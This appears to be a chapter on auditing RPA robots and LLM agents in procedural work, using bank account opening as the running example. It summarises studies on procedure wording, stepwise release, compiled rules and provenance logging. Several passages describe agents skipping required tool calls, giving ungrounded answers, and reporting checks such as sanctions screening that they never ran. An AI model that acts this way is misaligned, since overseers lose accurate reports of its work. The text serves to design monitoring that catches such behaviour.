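Eulerich, Waddoups and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation (RPA)*, interviewed people who worked with software robots about the drawbacks. Accounting Today's *5 key challenges with RPA* describes the sample as 26 people at one Fortune 500 company, while the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* mentions "various companies". Accounting Today is probably right, because the passages it quotes from the paper concern a single company and its external auditor. The researchers then showed their findings to 16 chief audit executives, 22 IT audit specialists and the company's external auditors, which may explain the mention of "various companies".

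The interviewees described five problems. Managers used robots to patch a bad process instead of redesigning it. They underestimated what maintenance, security and testing would cost. They disagreed about how much freedom departments should have to build their own robots. The other two, weak oversight and the loss of knowledge about the process, matter most for auditing.

Oversight was weak partly because robots were easy to build. Some interviewees said the company could not track them all because departments had not registered every robot with IT. One leader knew of 185 and said there could be more. Auditors can't use a robot's log if they don't know the robot exists, and the external auditor found robots that were material to the audit but unknown to the company's financial reporting team.

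The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles property and purchasing for the US government, had an inventory and a written policy. In December 2022 it had 119 active robots. Its policy required automatic alerts if a robot accessed or moved more data than authorized, weekly log reviews by the employees who ran the robots, and an annual review of each robot. GSA never built the alerts, the employees never got access to the logs, and the annual reviews weren't completed.

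GSA's staff told the inspector general that many of the policy's requirements were unrealistic. In February 2023 the agency deleted all three requirements. An auditor who checked only against the revised policy would have had nothing to report on these points, even though supervision of the robots had not improved. GSA agreed with the inspector general's recommendations but did not entirely agree with the finding. The inspector general's office lists four of the seven recommendations as open, including one to ensure that the monitoring controls work.

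GSA has made more progress in addressing a separate 2023 audit, which found that the agency had claimed savings of over 240,000 hours a year without verifying them with the robots' users. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* concluded in June 2026 that the agency had taken appropriate corrective action.

### Staff who forget how the process works

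Eulerich and colleagues' interviewees feared that employees who no longer do a task might forget what it involves, and that the people who built or managed a robot might leave without having documented it. HUD had a version of the second problem because it relied heavily on contractors. When it stopped funding the main contract in March 2022, its own staff lacked the capacity to maintain the robots properly.

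At KAS Bank, Oshri and Plugge interviewed 15 people who worked with software robots. Staff became unsure who was responsible for what after the robots took over parts of the process. A clerk had previously entered every field of a transaction and knew whom to ask when something was unclear. With the robots, the clerk received an exception report and had to repair one field while seeing little of the data around it. Some employees took the chance to learn how to redesign the process, while others found the work discouraging and looked for different jobs.

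Some of this ignorance predated the robots. KAS Bank's employees had specialized in their own steps for years, and nobody could describe the whole process when the developers tried to map it. The consultants in Kraus and colleagues' study said that process documentation rarely existed and that writing it made employees more familiar with their own work. An automation project may therefore increase knowledge of a process at first, before years without practice erode it.

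Mirispelakotuwa's *Unveiling Dynamics Between Robotic Process Automation and Process Knowledge Loss* distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that employees can lose: the order of the activities, the circumstances that affect them, and what employees learned by doing the work. A bank can preserve the first kind in a written procedure. The third is mostly tacit, and a clerk needs it to recognize that a rule no longer fits. The research is still at an early stage, and it has also found that organizations keep some process knowledge after automation.

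Brás, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Business, IT, and Human Capital*, studied the governance and auditing of robots more broadly, using 155 sources and interviews with practitioners. They warn that an organization may lose critical process knowledge without comprehensive documentation. They favour central or shared control for companies new to RPA and more departmental freedom for experienced ones. Their sources include consultants' and vendors' accounts as well as academic work, and many repeat the same advice, so they provide less independent evidence than a reader might expect from 155 sources.

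Interviews can establish that a problem has occurred and show how it came about. The auditor's discovery of unknown robots is a good example, because it is a specific event that contradicted what the company believed. But interviews with 26 people at one company can't show how common such robots are elsewhere. The problem is less likely to be peculiar to that company if dozens of outside audit specialists recognize it, but that still doesn't show how common it is. Interviews are weaker evidence that people forget how to do a task, because people may not notice this in themselves. A researcher could test for it by asking employees to do the task by hand several years after a robot took it over.

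### Why an auditor can test a fixed program once

Employees apply a rule unevenly, so an auditor has to check several of their cases. An older text of an international auditing standard, reproduced by Chartered Accountants Ireland, cautions against assuming that people apply a manual control consistently. By contrast, the Australian standard setter, AUASB (2021), says one benefit of IT is that it applies predefined rules consistently to large volumes of data.

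PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a listed company's controls over financial reporting, uses this difference in a method called benchmarking, which relies on entirely automated controls being "generally not subject to breakdowns due to human failure". The auditor tests the control once to set a baseline. The following year, the auditor tests the company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations, and verifies that the automated control has not changed. A report showing when programmers last compiled the software can serve as evidence of this. If the general controls are effective and the automated control is unchanged, the auditor may conclude that it still works without repeating the earlier tests of its operation.

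The same reasoning lets one tested run stand for many within a year. A robot's result can be written as

y = f(x, s)

where x is the application, f the script and s the surroundings, meaning every table, setting and screen that the script depends on. If f and s stay the same, the same x gives the same y. The auditor can also read f and see which applications follow which branch, so one test of a branch tells the auditor a great deal about the others that take it.

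An automated procedure's results depend as much on the data and settings it uses as on its code. The PCAOB gives the example of an interest calculation that depends on a table of rates. Insight Magazine, an accountancy magazine, describes a control that matches invoices above $50 to orders and receipts. Someone who raises that threshold to $50,000 disables most of the control without changing its code.

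Unchanged software can also become wrong when the business changes. AS 2201 gives the example of a control designed for a file with only positive amounts, which stops being effective once the company starts posting credits. The auditor therefore has to set a new baseline from time to time. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 12* lists failure to make necessary program changes as a separate risk.

Benchmarking suits RPA robots less well than ordinary accounting software. It works best when the application is stable and the company can't easily alter it, but the register robot depends on a website that someone else can redesign at any time. AS 2201 covers only financial reporting, so it doesn't govern the bank's sanctions search, but the logic of benchmarking still applies there as long as its premises hold.

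### Which premises fail for an agent

An agent can take different steps when it receives the same application twice, so a single test shows only one of the possible results. Suppose an agent skips the sanctions search in one run out of twenty. It has a 95% chance of passing a single test, but the bank should expect about 50 missing searches in a thousand applications.

The program may also change without the bank's knowledge if an outside provider updates the model, because the update won't appear in the bank's own change records. The bank can reduce this risk by insisting on a fixed version, but it will need a new baseline when the provider withdraws that version. It also has to treat a reworded instruction as a program change, because a new sentence in the procedure can alter how the agent carries out steps the sentence doesn't mention.

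Suppose the bank solved both problems with a frozen model that always took the same path on the same input. The auditor still couldn't read the model as a set of branches and work out which applications it would treat alike, so a successful test on the furniture importer would be weak evidence about a shipping company whose ownership chart was drawn differently. With the register robot, the auditor can see from the script that both companies go through the same lines of code.

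Benchmarking is still useful for the ordinary code around the agent. For example, the bank could add a fixed check that blocks step F until the sanctions tool has returned a result for every owner the agent entered. An auditor could test that check once and rely on it as long as the check and its surroundings stayed the same. But the agent would still have to identify the owners in step C, and if it entered the wrong names, the check would let step F proceed once the tool had returned results for them.

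## Choosing how tightly the procedure binds the agent

A bank that hands account opening to an agent can leave nearly every decision to the model or almost none of them. With a coded check in front of step F, the agent works as it likes until it tries to decide on an application. The bank could allow more freedom by only telling the agent the six steps, or much less by programming all six and calling the model only to read documents. From loosest to tightest, the main options are:

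| Option | What sets the next step | What an auditor knows before the run |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure as prose in the prompt | The model | The instructions |
| Formal wording (MUST, SHOULD, MAY) | The model | The instructions, and which of them are compulsory |
| One step at a time | A server with a fixed list | The order of the instructions |
| Program that calls the model at set points | Code, sometimes using the model's answer | Every possible route |
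| Fully coded steps | Code | Every route and the rule behind each result |

### How each option works

In the loosest arrangement, the bank pastes its whole procedure into the prompt, the text the model receives at the start, and the model works out what to do next. This needs no programming, and the agent can look ahead, go back or notice that two instructions conflict. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (2026) argues that this is also the most reliable arrangement for procedural work. It reports better results when the model had the entire procedure than when outside software managed the sequence of steps, which is called orchestration.

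*Agent-S* (Kulkarni, 2025) keeps the procedure in prose but has the model choose one action at a time, using the procedure and a memory of everything done so far. The system was designed for sellers on the online marketplace Flipkart. Across 220 synthetic conversations, GPT-4o-mini chose the right action 97.8% of the time, and the older GPT-3.5 only 56.5%. If errors were independent, an agent that was right 97.8% of the time would complete six steps without a mistake in about 87.5% of runs (0.978⁶). The agent could also get stuck asking for a valid listing number, since that is the sensible next step each time the seller types an invalid one. Ordinary code therefore ends the conversation if the agent repeats an action more than twice.

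Formal wording keeps the procedure in the prompt but marks how binding each instruction is. It borrows the keywords of RFC 2119, a 1997 document for writers of internet standards, in which MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD a recommendation and MAY an option. According to Strands Agents' *Introducing Strands Agent SOPs*, which presents an open-source format from Amazon Web Services, the keywords give "precise control over agent behavior without rigid scripting". That overstates the control, because nothing stops the agent from skipping a step marked MUST. The benefit to the auditor is clearer. If the bank writes that the agent MUST screen every owner and SHOULD get the ownership chart from the register, failing to screen an owner is a breach, while getting the chart elsewhere only requires an explanation.

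With stepwise release, the model doesn't control the order of the steps. A server gives the agent one step at a time, as in the experiment by Schabert and Peters, so the agent can't see what comes later. The auditor gets a record for each step and can look for the one where a bad run went wrong. But the server releases the next step when the agent reports that it has finished the current one, so reaching step E doesn't by itself prove that the agent ran the sanctions search in step D.

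When a program calls the model at set points, code controls the whole sequence. The bank's program would fetch the register entry, ask the model to list the owners shown on a chart, and then search the sanctions lists for every name the model returned. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues for this division because loops, branches and sequences must be executed exactly as specified, and a language model can't guarantee that, since it samples its output from probabilities. Summaries and judgement calls have no single correct output, so they can stay with the model.

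Fully coded steps use no model. They have the same strengths and weaknesses as RPA robots and cost very little to run. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026), which describes moving proven work from agents into code, gives rough figures in tokens, the word fragments providers usually charge for. An agent that reasons between fixed checkpoints uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens, a structured workflow that calls the model only to interpret or classify uses 1,000 to 5,000, and coded steps use none.

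There are plausible arguments for each option, but little evidence isolates the effect of the degree of control. According to *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (2026), a paper on translating old business software, it is unclear whether letting a model manage the order of the steps has any measurable benefit when everything else is equal.

### What careful wording does

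In SOP-Bench, Nandi and colleagues tested 11 models with two simple agent designs, giving the agents each procedure as prose in the prompt. The best combination averaged 72% correct across all the procedures. The best score on individual procedures ranged from 100% on patient intake to 58% on the know-your-business task. Newer models weren't always better. Claude 4 Opus achieved the 72%, while the later Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached 63% with the same agent design. These models are now old, so the exact scores matter less than the risk that a bank could lose accuracy by accepting its provider's upgrade, even if its procedure stays the same.

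A bank can also constrain an agent by taking tools away. Nandi and colleagues tested an agent on a video-annotation procedure. It got 37% of tasks right when it had only the six tools it needed, and 21% when it also had 20 irrelevant ones.

Schabert and Peters measured the effect of wording in what they call a bridge study, with 8,618 trials of one model, DeepSeek V3.2. They gave it the original prose, the prose with a list of tools attached, a formal version in the prompt, and the same formal version one step at a time. These are the averages over 12 sets of tasks:

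| Version of the procedure | Correct | Correct and grounded | Ungrounded share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prose | 60.8% | 60.6% | 0.3% |
| Prose plus tool list | 61.5% | 61.2% | 0.4% |
| Formal wording | 82.6% | 78.4% | 5.1% |
| Formal wording, one step at a time | 78.0% | 77.8% | 0.2% |

The rewriting raised accuracy by nearly 22 percentage points, far more than stepwise release did in any overall comparison. The keywords contributed little to this gain, since adding MUST and SHOULD alone made almost no difference in early trials. The version that worked also spelled out some of what the original had left to the reader: which tool to call at each step and with which inputs, the thresholds for decisions, and how to handle unusual cases.

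The same precision also made it easier for an agent to skip tool calls, since it can often infer the answer from the case data once the procedure contains exact thresholds. The share of correct answers that were ungrounded rose from 0.3% to 5.1%. A manager who looked only at accuracy would have missed this increase, because accuracy improved from 61% to 83%.

The size of the improvement probably overstates the benefit of rewriting. Nandi and colleagues deliberately put ambiguous instructions and irrelevant detail into SOP-Bench's procedures, so an editor had a lot to fix. Schabert and Peters also tested the formal versions on the same tasks they had used to find and correct errors in them.

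### One step at a time, in 15,475 trials

The know-your-business cases were part of a larger experiment in which Schabert and Peters compared putting formal wording in the prompt with releasing the same wording step by step. They ran 15,475 trials with four open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 13 sets of SOP-Bench tasks, including patient intake, dangerous goods and customer complaints. Schabert works for Amazon Web Services and Amazon researchers built SOP-Bench, so the test isn't independent.

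The main results cover 12 of the 13 sets, because one procedure branches too widely for the adherence measure. A run counts as adherent if the agent called at least half of the expected tools. In each cell below, the left figure is for agents given the whole procedure in the prompt, and the right figure is for agents given one step at a time.

| Model | Adherent runs | Correct and grounded | Change in all correct answers |
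|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points (could be chance) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points |

Ungrounded answers fell from 2.1–4.5% of trials to 0.2–0.3%. These figures are averages across tasks, but on the know-your-business task, shortcuts had produced almost half of some models' correct answers. One likely reason is that this task ends in a choice between approving and escalating, so an agent can often guess correctly.

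The three larger models stopped taking shortcuts but gained few grounded correct answers in return. Kimi K2.5 lost 2.1 points of ungrounded correct answers and gained no grounded ones. A bank using it would make roughly four more wrong decisions per hundred applications in return for knowing more about how the agent reached the others. Schabert and Peters describe this as exchanging unaudited accuracy for audited accuracy, but it is a poor trade if the bank mainly wants to keep sanctioned owners out.

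Ministral, the small model, gained 6.5 points of grounded accuracy. About two-thirds of the gain came from cases it had already been getting right without following the procedure, and the rest is small enough to be due to chance.

Stepwise release also made the agents' behaviour somewhat easier to predict. Schabert and Peters found that the share of adherent runs that took the most common sequence of tool calls rose for every model, from a range of 53–74% to 58–79%. The change was statistically clear only for DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 5. On the dangerous-goods procedure, GLM 5 went from six different sequences to one, but on video classification, Ministral went from 44 to 85. The server fixes the order in which the agent receives instructions, but the agent can still carry out each one in several ways.

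The results differed most between straightforward and branching procedures. Averaged over the four models, grounded accuracy rose by 39.8 points on detecting falsified web traffic and by 13.3 on patient intake, where agents had often ignored the procedure when it was in the prompt. It fell on two decision trees, by 21.6 points on video classification and by 14.0 on the harder of two procedures for detecting referral abuse. An agent that sees one step at a time can't tell which later branch a detail will matter for. Schabert and Peters suggest having the server choose the next step from the tool results, but they haven't built this. The bank would need something like it, because a risky customer requires checks that an ordinary one doesn't.

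Stepwise release cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much, because the system sent the model the whole conversation again at every step. For Kimi K2.5, it raised the price of a task from 2.1 to 4.4 US cents and the time from 37 to 81 seconds. Storing the repeated text would reduce the extra cost. Even without that, these sums are tiny compared with a clerk's wages.

It isn't clear which part of the method produced the results, because agents under stepwise release received shorter instructions, couldn't look ahead, and got extra directions with each step. One of these directions was to treat an empty tool result as a success. That may be harmless in a benchmark, but an empty result from a sanctions search can mean that the owner isn't on the list or that the search failed.

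### What counts as following the procedure

The adherence figures depend on a generous definition. For each run, let *C* be the set of tools that the agent called and *N* the set it was expected to call. Then

coverage = |*C* ∩ *N*| / |*N*|

and the run is adherent if coverage is at least 0.5. Suppose the bank expects four tools: a register lookup, an ownership lookup, a sanctions search and a risk calculator. An agent that looks up the register and the owners and then approves the account has a coverage of 2/4. It is adherent, although it has neither screened anybody nor scored the risk. The measure also ignores the order of the calls, the names that the agent searched for and whether it used the results. An adherence of 99% is therefore a much weaker achievement than 99% conformance.

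Schabert and Peters write in their introduction that agents answered know-your-business cases without running any verification tools, but the measure, as defined, can't show this.

The gain holds at any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7. But when Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, stepwise release lowered adherence for the two most accurate models, from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5.

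That reversal could mean the two models skipped more of the required work, or only that they stopped early for good reasons more often. For example, a company with a revoked registration may not need a risk score. The benchmark doesn't list the tools each case requires, so Schabert and Peters tried to reconstruct the lists from successful runs. Lists based on runs with the whole procedure in the prompt made stepwise release look worse, and lists based on stepwise runs made the prompt look worse by a similar margin. Schabert and Peters conclude that the fall in ungrounded answers is solid for Ministral but depends on the definition for the larger models.

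A bank would be better placed than the benchmark's users, because it can state which checks each kind of applicant needs and count a run as complete only if the agent made all of them.

### Two faulty procedures

In pilot runs of the customer-service task, agents with stepwise release scored 14 points below agents that had the whole procedure. The step records showed that the cause was the order of the rules in steps 9 and 10. The rule for escalating a complaint came before the rule for marking it as resolved, so agents matched cases to the escalation rule before considering whether the complaint was already resolved. A second AI agent, given the records of the failures, corrected the order in under a minute, which reduced the gap to 4 points.

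Schabert and Peters rightly present this as a success for step records. With the whole procedure in the prompt, somebody would have had to search hundreds of conversations for the cause. But the fault also did more damage under stepwise release, probably because an agent given the whole procedure can see both rules and compare them. The researchers knew there was a fault to find because they had an answer key, whereas a company without one would have seen a log of properly executed escalations.

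In the warehouse task, the barcode tool was faulty, so an agent that followed the procedure exactly could have scored at most 58.7%. The agent given the whole procedure did better than the one given a step at a time because the case data happened to include a column with the correct barcode result, and the better-scoring agent read that column instead of relying on the tool.

Schabert and Peters conclude from this that accuracy can mislead when nobody can see how an agent got its answers. In a real warehouse, though, the agent that bypassed the broken scanner would have handled more packages correctly. Nothing suggests that it had noticed the defect, so it might have bypassed a working scanner too.

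Schabert and Peters left the warehouse task out of their main results, which is reasonable when the tool and the answer key disagree. Before the main test, they also corrected errors, such as wrong tool names and faulty branches, in the procedures for four sets of tasks. Their results are therefore for agents bound to recently corrected procedures, and a bank whose procedure is several years out of date should expect worse results.

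### Compiling the rules

In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested a design that lies between stepwise release and a program. They used SOPBench, which is a different benchmark from SOP-Bench. Its simulated customers make requests that the rules may or may not permit, so an agent must carry out some and refuse others. The rules are machine-readable, and the benchmark's standard prompt is a prose version of them.

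Yu and colleagues wrote a compiler, an ordinary program without a language model, that turns these rules into structured instructions resembling code. For a credit-card application, the instructions begin by collecting the customer's details. They then call a separate routine for each rule. Each routine contains the rule and a way to verify it, and requires a verdict with an excerpt from the tool result as evidence. If a required check fails, the agent must refuse and cite the evidence.

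The researchers compared the standard prose, the complete compiled instructions, and a version that showed the agent only the part it was working on while software kept track of its position. The share of 125 banking tasks that each model passed was:

| Model | Standard prose | Compiled, all visible | Compiled, current part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4% | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6% | 85.6% | 88.8% |
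| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6% | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 75.2% | 48.8% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash got better at refusing impermissible requests, while its success at carrying out permissible ones barely changed. It correctly refused 68.6% of the 86 impermissible requests with the standard prose, 93.0% with the compiled instructions, and all of them when it saw only the current part. A bank would welcome this, since opening an account for a sanctioned owner is a much worse mistake than asking an honest importer for another document.

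The scores exclude nine tasks that no earlier agent had passed, in some cases because of simulator defects. If all nine count as failures, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores drop to 65.7%, 80.6% and 86.6%, but their order stays the same.

Showing only the current part of the procedure harmed the two weakest models in Yu and colleagues' study, whereas Schabert and Peters's small model did better with one step at a time. Schabert and Peters's server gives the agent the next instruction on a fixed list, while an agent in Yu and colleagues' system has to open each check, return a verdict and choose the branch. This extra bookkeeping alone doesn't seem to explain the harm, because the weak models' scores did not fall by a statistically clear amount when Yu and colleagues required the same bookkeeping but left all the instructions visible. Both weak models could also identify their place in the procedure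 when asked, but they didn't act on it reliably. GPT-4o-mini often continued making checks after it had completed the customer's request.

Another comparison helps show whether the agent must be prevented from looking ahead. Yu and colleagues kept all the instructions visible to DeepSeek-V4-Flash but put the current part at the top. Across 819 tasks from seven kinds of business, the model passed 88.2% with the ordinary compiled text, 91.0% with the current part on top, and 92.9% with everything else hidden. A capable agent thus got more than half of the benefit from being shown clearly where it was in the procedure. A bank might accept a slightly lower score to let the agent see what comes next, particularly in branching procedures.

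The system doesn't block anything. An agent can open an account before finishing the checks, but the software's record shows that the agent acted too early or gave a verdict without matching evidence. Yu and colleagues chose not to block actions because customers change their minds and evidence can arrive in several valid orders. For irreversible actions, they recommend building hard blocks into the tools themselves.

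The compiler works only on machine-readable rules, so a bank would first have to translate its clerks' manual, including the gaps, into that form. Yu and colleagues didn't test that step.

### Turning past runs into code

A bank whose agent has already opened thousands of accounts could base its procedure on those runs instead of a manual. In *TraceCompiler*, El Yadouni and Li (2026) try to turn recurring runs into programs that call a model only where a decision remains open.

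The main difficulty is that agents do things in an order that may not matter. A process map drawn from neighbouring steps would treat every common sequence as part of the procedure. El Yadouni and Li require one call to come before another only if the later call uses a value that only the earlier one could have supplied. They tested this on synthetic conversations about travel bookings for which they knew the real dependencies. Only 58% of neighbouring calls depended on each other. An automated version of their rule found 94% of the real dependencies, and 93% of the dependencies it proposed were real. Most of that accuracy came from the cruder principle of picking the most recent call that could have supplied the value.

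El Yadouni and Li compiled one recurring task in full, a request for money through the payment app Venmo. In three runs, agents had made 34 calls, about half of them to read the app's documentation. The compiled version needed 11. To test it on new cases, they built it from two of the runs and tried it on the third, in each of the three combinations. It passed 15 of 21 checks. All six failures came from one combination. In the run used for that test, the person who owed the money wasn't among the user's Venmo friends, and neither of the runs used to build the program had used the phone's contact list. The program stopped without sending a request. That counts as a failure in the benchmark, but a bank would much prefer it to a program that guessed whom to ask for the money.

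In another task, agents had changed a music playlist, but the logs didn't record whether they had added or removed songs, so the compiler produced no program. An auditor should like a compiler that stops when the logs are ambiguous, but El Yadouni and Li don't know how often this would happen, because they compiled only two of 56 recurring tasks. They also had to transcribe the Venmo program by hand and write rules for interpreting the requests, so the result of 15 out of 21 reflects their own work as well as the compiler's.

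They first concluded that the program needed both ways of finding the recipient, since agents had used both. When they tested the alternatives, the phone's contact list alone worked in all three cases. Logs can't show whether routes the agents didn't take would have worked, so an engineer who builds a procedure only from logs may require steps that agents took only out of habit.

Compiling also makes the agent less able to recover from change. An agent that reads the documentation every time can adapt when a service changes, but a compiled program may keep using the old assumptions and produce a wrong result without raising an error. El Yadouni and Li acknowledge that they have no way to detect this. The register robot has the same weakness.

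### Framed autonomy

An organization can also write down limits instead of steps. In their manifesto, Calvanese and colleagues call this framed autonomy. A frame is a set of rules and restrictions within which an agent may decide how to reach its goal.

Calvanese and colleagues distinguish a normative frame, which states what the agent must or must not do, from an operational frame, which sets out how to do it. For example, a university's requirement that an agent reject every late assignment is normative. Operational instructions might add that the agent must look up the student's name, record it in a database and email the student. They suggest replacing these three instructions with a single prohibition on deleting a rejected assignment without informing the student. The agent could then send the email before or after making the record.

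However, the replacement drops the requirement to record the rejection, so an agent that emails the student but never records it has still obeyed the prohibition. People who write frames can leave things out as easily as people who write steps, and this omission is in an example that experts chose to explain the idea.

For the bank, a frame might require the agent to collect documents first, decide last, and identify the owners before screening them. If the agent does each of the six steps once, it can arrange the four middle steps in 4! = 24 ways. Identifying comes before screening in half of them, so 12 traces are acceptable. An auditor can no longer compare a run with one correct sequence and has to test it against each rule instead. Software can do this easily if the log contains the necessary facts.

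Frames can also allow workarounds. If the rule is to confirm the company's existence from an official source, an agent that gets a certified extract by email while the register is offline has still followed it. But the auditor now has to judge whether the extract was official, whereas before it was enough to check that the agent had consulted the register.

*Design and Implementation of Agentic Orchestrations and Orchestration of Agents* (2026) compares an agent that knows its frame with one that has none. It rates the framed agent as easier to trace and still highly autonomous, but possibly slower to react to change. In its example, the frame might hinder an agent that controls a room's lights when a thunderstorm suddenly darkens the sky after the lights have already been on for ten hours.

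Keeping agents inside a frame is still largely unsolved. Calvanese and colleagues list several open questions, including which language to write frames in, how to enforce them with large organizations' existing software, and how to design agents that use them. *Supporting Autonomous Process Execution within a Multi-Perspective Constraint Frame via Numeric Planning* (2026) makes one version of a frame executable. A planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions, works out how to finish a partly completed run within the rules. It has to keep the earlier steps exactly as they were logged. The method doesn't yet handle the uncertainty of real work, such as whether an applicant will send a missing document.

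Some rules don't depend on the agent's cooperation. Calvanese and colleagues give the example of a company where employees and agents can create and pay purchase orders only through a central system, which requires a second person's approval. The coded check in front of step F works the same way, and it leaves the agent free to decide how to investigate the owners.

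## Recording what the agent does

When a bank leaves its agent more freedom, an auditor can learn less about a particular run from the procedure and depends more on the record. Someone who wasn't there should be able to work out from the record what the agent did, with what information and on whose authority. The one-line log entry for step D in case 2041 isn't enough, because it doesn't include the name of anyone the agent searched for.

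### A record of one step

A fuller record of the same step might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and step | 2041, step D (sanctions screening) |
| Tool call | Sanctions search, call number 2041-D-1 |
| Input | Larch Furniture Imports; Marta Keller, born 1971; Jan Olsen, born 1980 |
| Output | 3 names searched, no match |
| Time | 09:06:11 to 09:06:13 |
| Identity and permissions | Account-opening agent, under its own login; may search the lists but not edit them |
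| Versions | Exact model version, prompt 14, procedure 3.2 |
| Data relied on | Sanctions list as of 06:00 that day; owners' names from the register extract saved in step B |
| Human approval | Not required for this step |

Suppose a government adds Jan Olsen to its sanctions list the next day. An auditor who repeats the search a month later will get a match, and can tell that the agent didn't miss the name only from the date of the list it searched. Without the procedure's version number, the auditor may judge the run by rules the bank wrote afterwards. And if the agent works under a clerk's login, its actions will appear in the log as the clerk's, much as a trainee doctor's work appeared in the hospital's log as a physician's.

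The record also has to include the agent's outputs, because an auditor who reruns the agent on the stored input may get different ones.

Some steps need a human's approval, such as opening an account for a risky customer. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists what counts as evidence of human oversight: a named reviewer, their authority to decide, the trigger for intervening, the escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The bank should probably also store what the reviewer saw, because a manager who approved an account after reading a one-line summary has checked much less than one who opened the ownership chart.

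### The agent's report and the tool's record

Evidence about a step can come from the agent's report, from the tool or system that received the request, or from what changed in the world. In step F, for example, the agent may report that it opened the account, and the bank's account system may show that it accepted the agent's request at 09:08. The resulting change would be a new account in the right company's name, but the system could accept the request and then reject it in overnight processing. A sanctions search changes nothing outside the tool, so for step D the tool's record is usually the best evidence that the search happened.

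The agent's report can't prove that the agent did the step, because the model can write "screened both owners, no match" whether or not it called the tool. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, calls this kind of evidence "declared" and ranks it as the weakest. The survey applies the same caution to an agent's stated reasoning, because a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a stored note it never mentions.

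A report is informative only if it would have been different had the agent skipped the step. Suppose, as before, that an agent skips one sanctions search in twenty. If it reports every search as done, a supervisor who has read the report still faces a 5% chance that there was no search. If the agent admits half of its omissions, the chance that a "done" report is false becomes

0.025 / (0.95 + 0.025) ≈ 2.6%

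which is still about 26 false reports in every thousand. The reports are worth keeping anyway, because they may give reasons that no tool records, such as why the agent dismissed a partial match on a name.

To check the reports, the bank can have the software around the agent, rather than the model, assign a number to every tool call. The tool stores the number in its own log. An auditor can then look up each reported step in the tool's log and compare the inputs and results. For a report that the agent screened both owners and found no match, the comparison could come out like this:

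| Tool's record | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| Both owners searched, no match | The report is consistent with the record |
| One owner searched, no match | The search was incomplete |
| Both owners searched, one possible match | The agent misreported the result or dismissed the match without explanation |
| No search | The agent skipped the step, or the tool failed to log it |

The auditor should also look for tool calls that the agent never reported.

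The last row of the table is ambiguous because logging can fail too. OpenTelemetry (2026), an open-source project that sets standards for monitoring software, points out on its blog that an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. The bank could reduce the ambiguity by having the tool number its entries consecutively, so that a gap in the numbers reveals a lost entry.

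The report can match the record perfectly even if the agent searched for the wrong people or the tool didn't work. In the warehouse experiment, the log would have accurately recorded the faulty barcode tool's wrong answers.

The auditor also has to trust whoever holds the log. Wang and colleagues distinguish traces that a system merely writes down from traces with protection against later changes. They found no mention of such protection in the descriptions of the monitoring and provenance systems they reviewed. One established technique is to give each log entry a code calculated from its content and from the previous code:

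*h*ᵢ = H(*r*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

where *r*ᵢ is the entry and H a function whose result changes if anything in its input changes. If somebody alters an old entry, the later codes no longer fit, and an auditor who kept a copy of a recent code can detect the change. This doesn't help if the entry was false when the system wrote it.

### Linking a decision to its evidence

A reviewer usually starts from a conclusion, such as the approval of the importer, and wants to know what it rests on. In a chronological log, that means searching through every event. A provenance graph stores the connections instead. Its points are actions and pieces of information, and its lines show how one relates to another. Wang and colleagues define nine relations, four of which would appear in case 2041 as follows:

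| Link | Relation | How the bank can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The search used the owners' names | Use | Read it from the log |
| The search produced "no match" | Generate | Read it from the log |
| The approval depended on that result | Depend-on | Replay the run with a different result, or track how the information flowed |
| The result justifies the approval | Support | A person or a model has to judge it |

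A decision can depend on a result that doesn't support it. If the agent misspelled an owner's name when searching, the empty result may have led it to approve the company, but it doesn't justify the approval. Wang and colleagues also don't link two events just because one followed the other, so the graph doesn't present a search as a reason for the approval only because the search came first.

Even if the bank recorded every word the model produces, the log wouldn't show what the decision depended on or whether the evidence justified it. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend logging at the level of steps and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to replay runs and on agreed rules for judging support. They base this on their definitions, not on an experiment. Replay is also hard because an agent that varies from run to run may change its decision for reasons unrelated to the altered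 result. The bank would therefore have to replay each version several times.

Wang and colleagues surveyed 71 works, which they found by following citations from fifteen starting points. None of the benchmarks they catalogued tests the entire chain from sources to final decision, so it is hard to say how reliable such graphs are in practice.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a system that builds this kind of graph automatically. The system runs alongside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and captures events such as the start of a session, each tool call and its result, and requests for permission. It also copies the session's transcript unchanged. A conventional program turns this material into an ordered set of records. A second AI agent then groups the records into units of work, groups those units into phases such as inspecting or validating, and adds links such as "produces", "checked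 by" and "supports". A reviewer can follow the links back from a final claim and open the original records.

The bottom layer doesn't rely on the working agent to report what it did, which is an advantage over earlier designs. But it records only what the agent's software sent and received, so a bank would still want to compare it with the sanctions tool's own log. The upper layers are interpretations of these records. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping and links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the underlying records visible.

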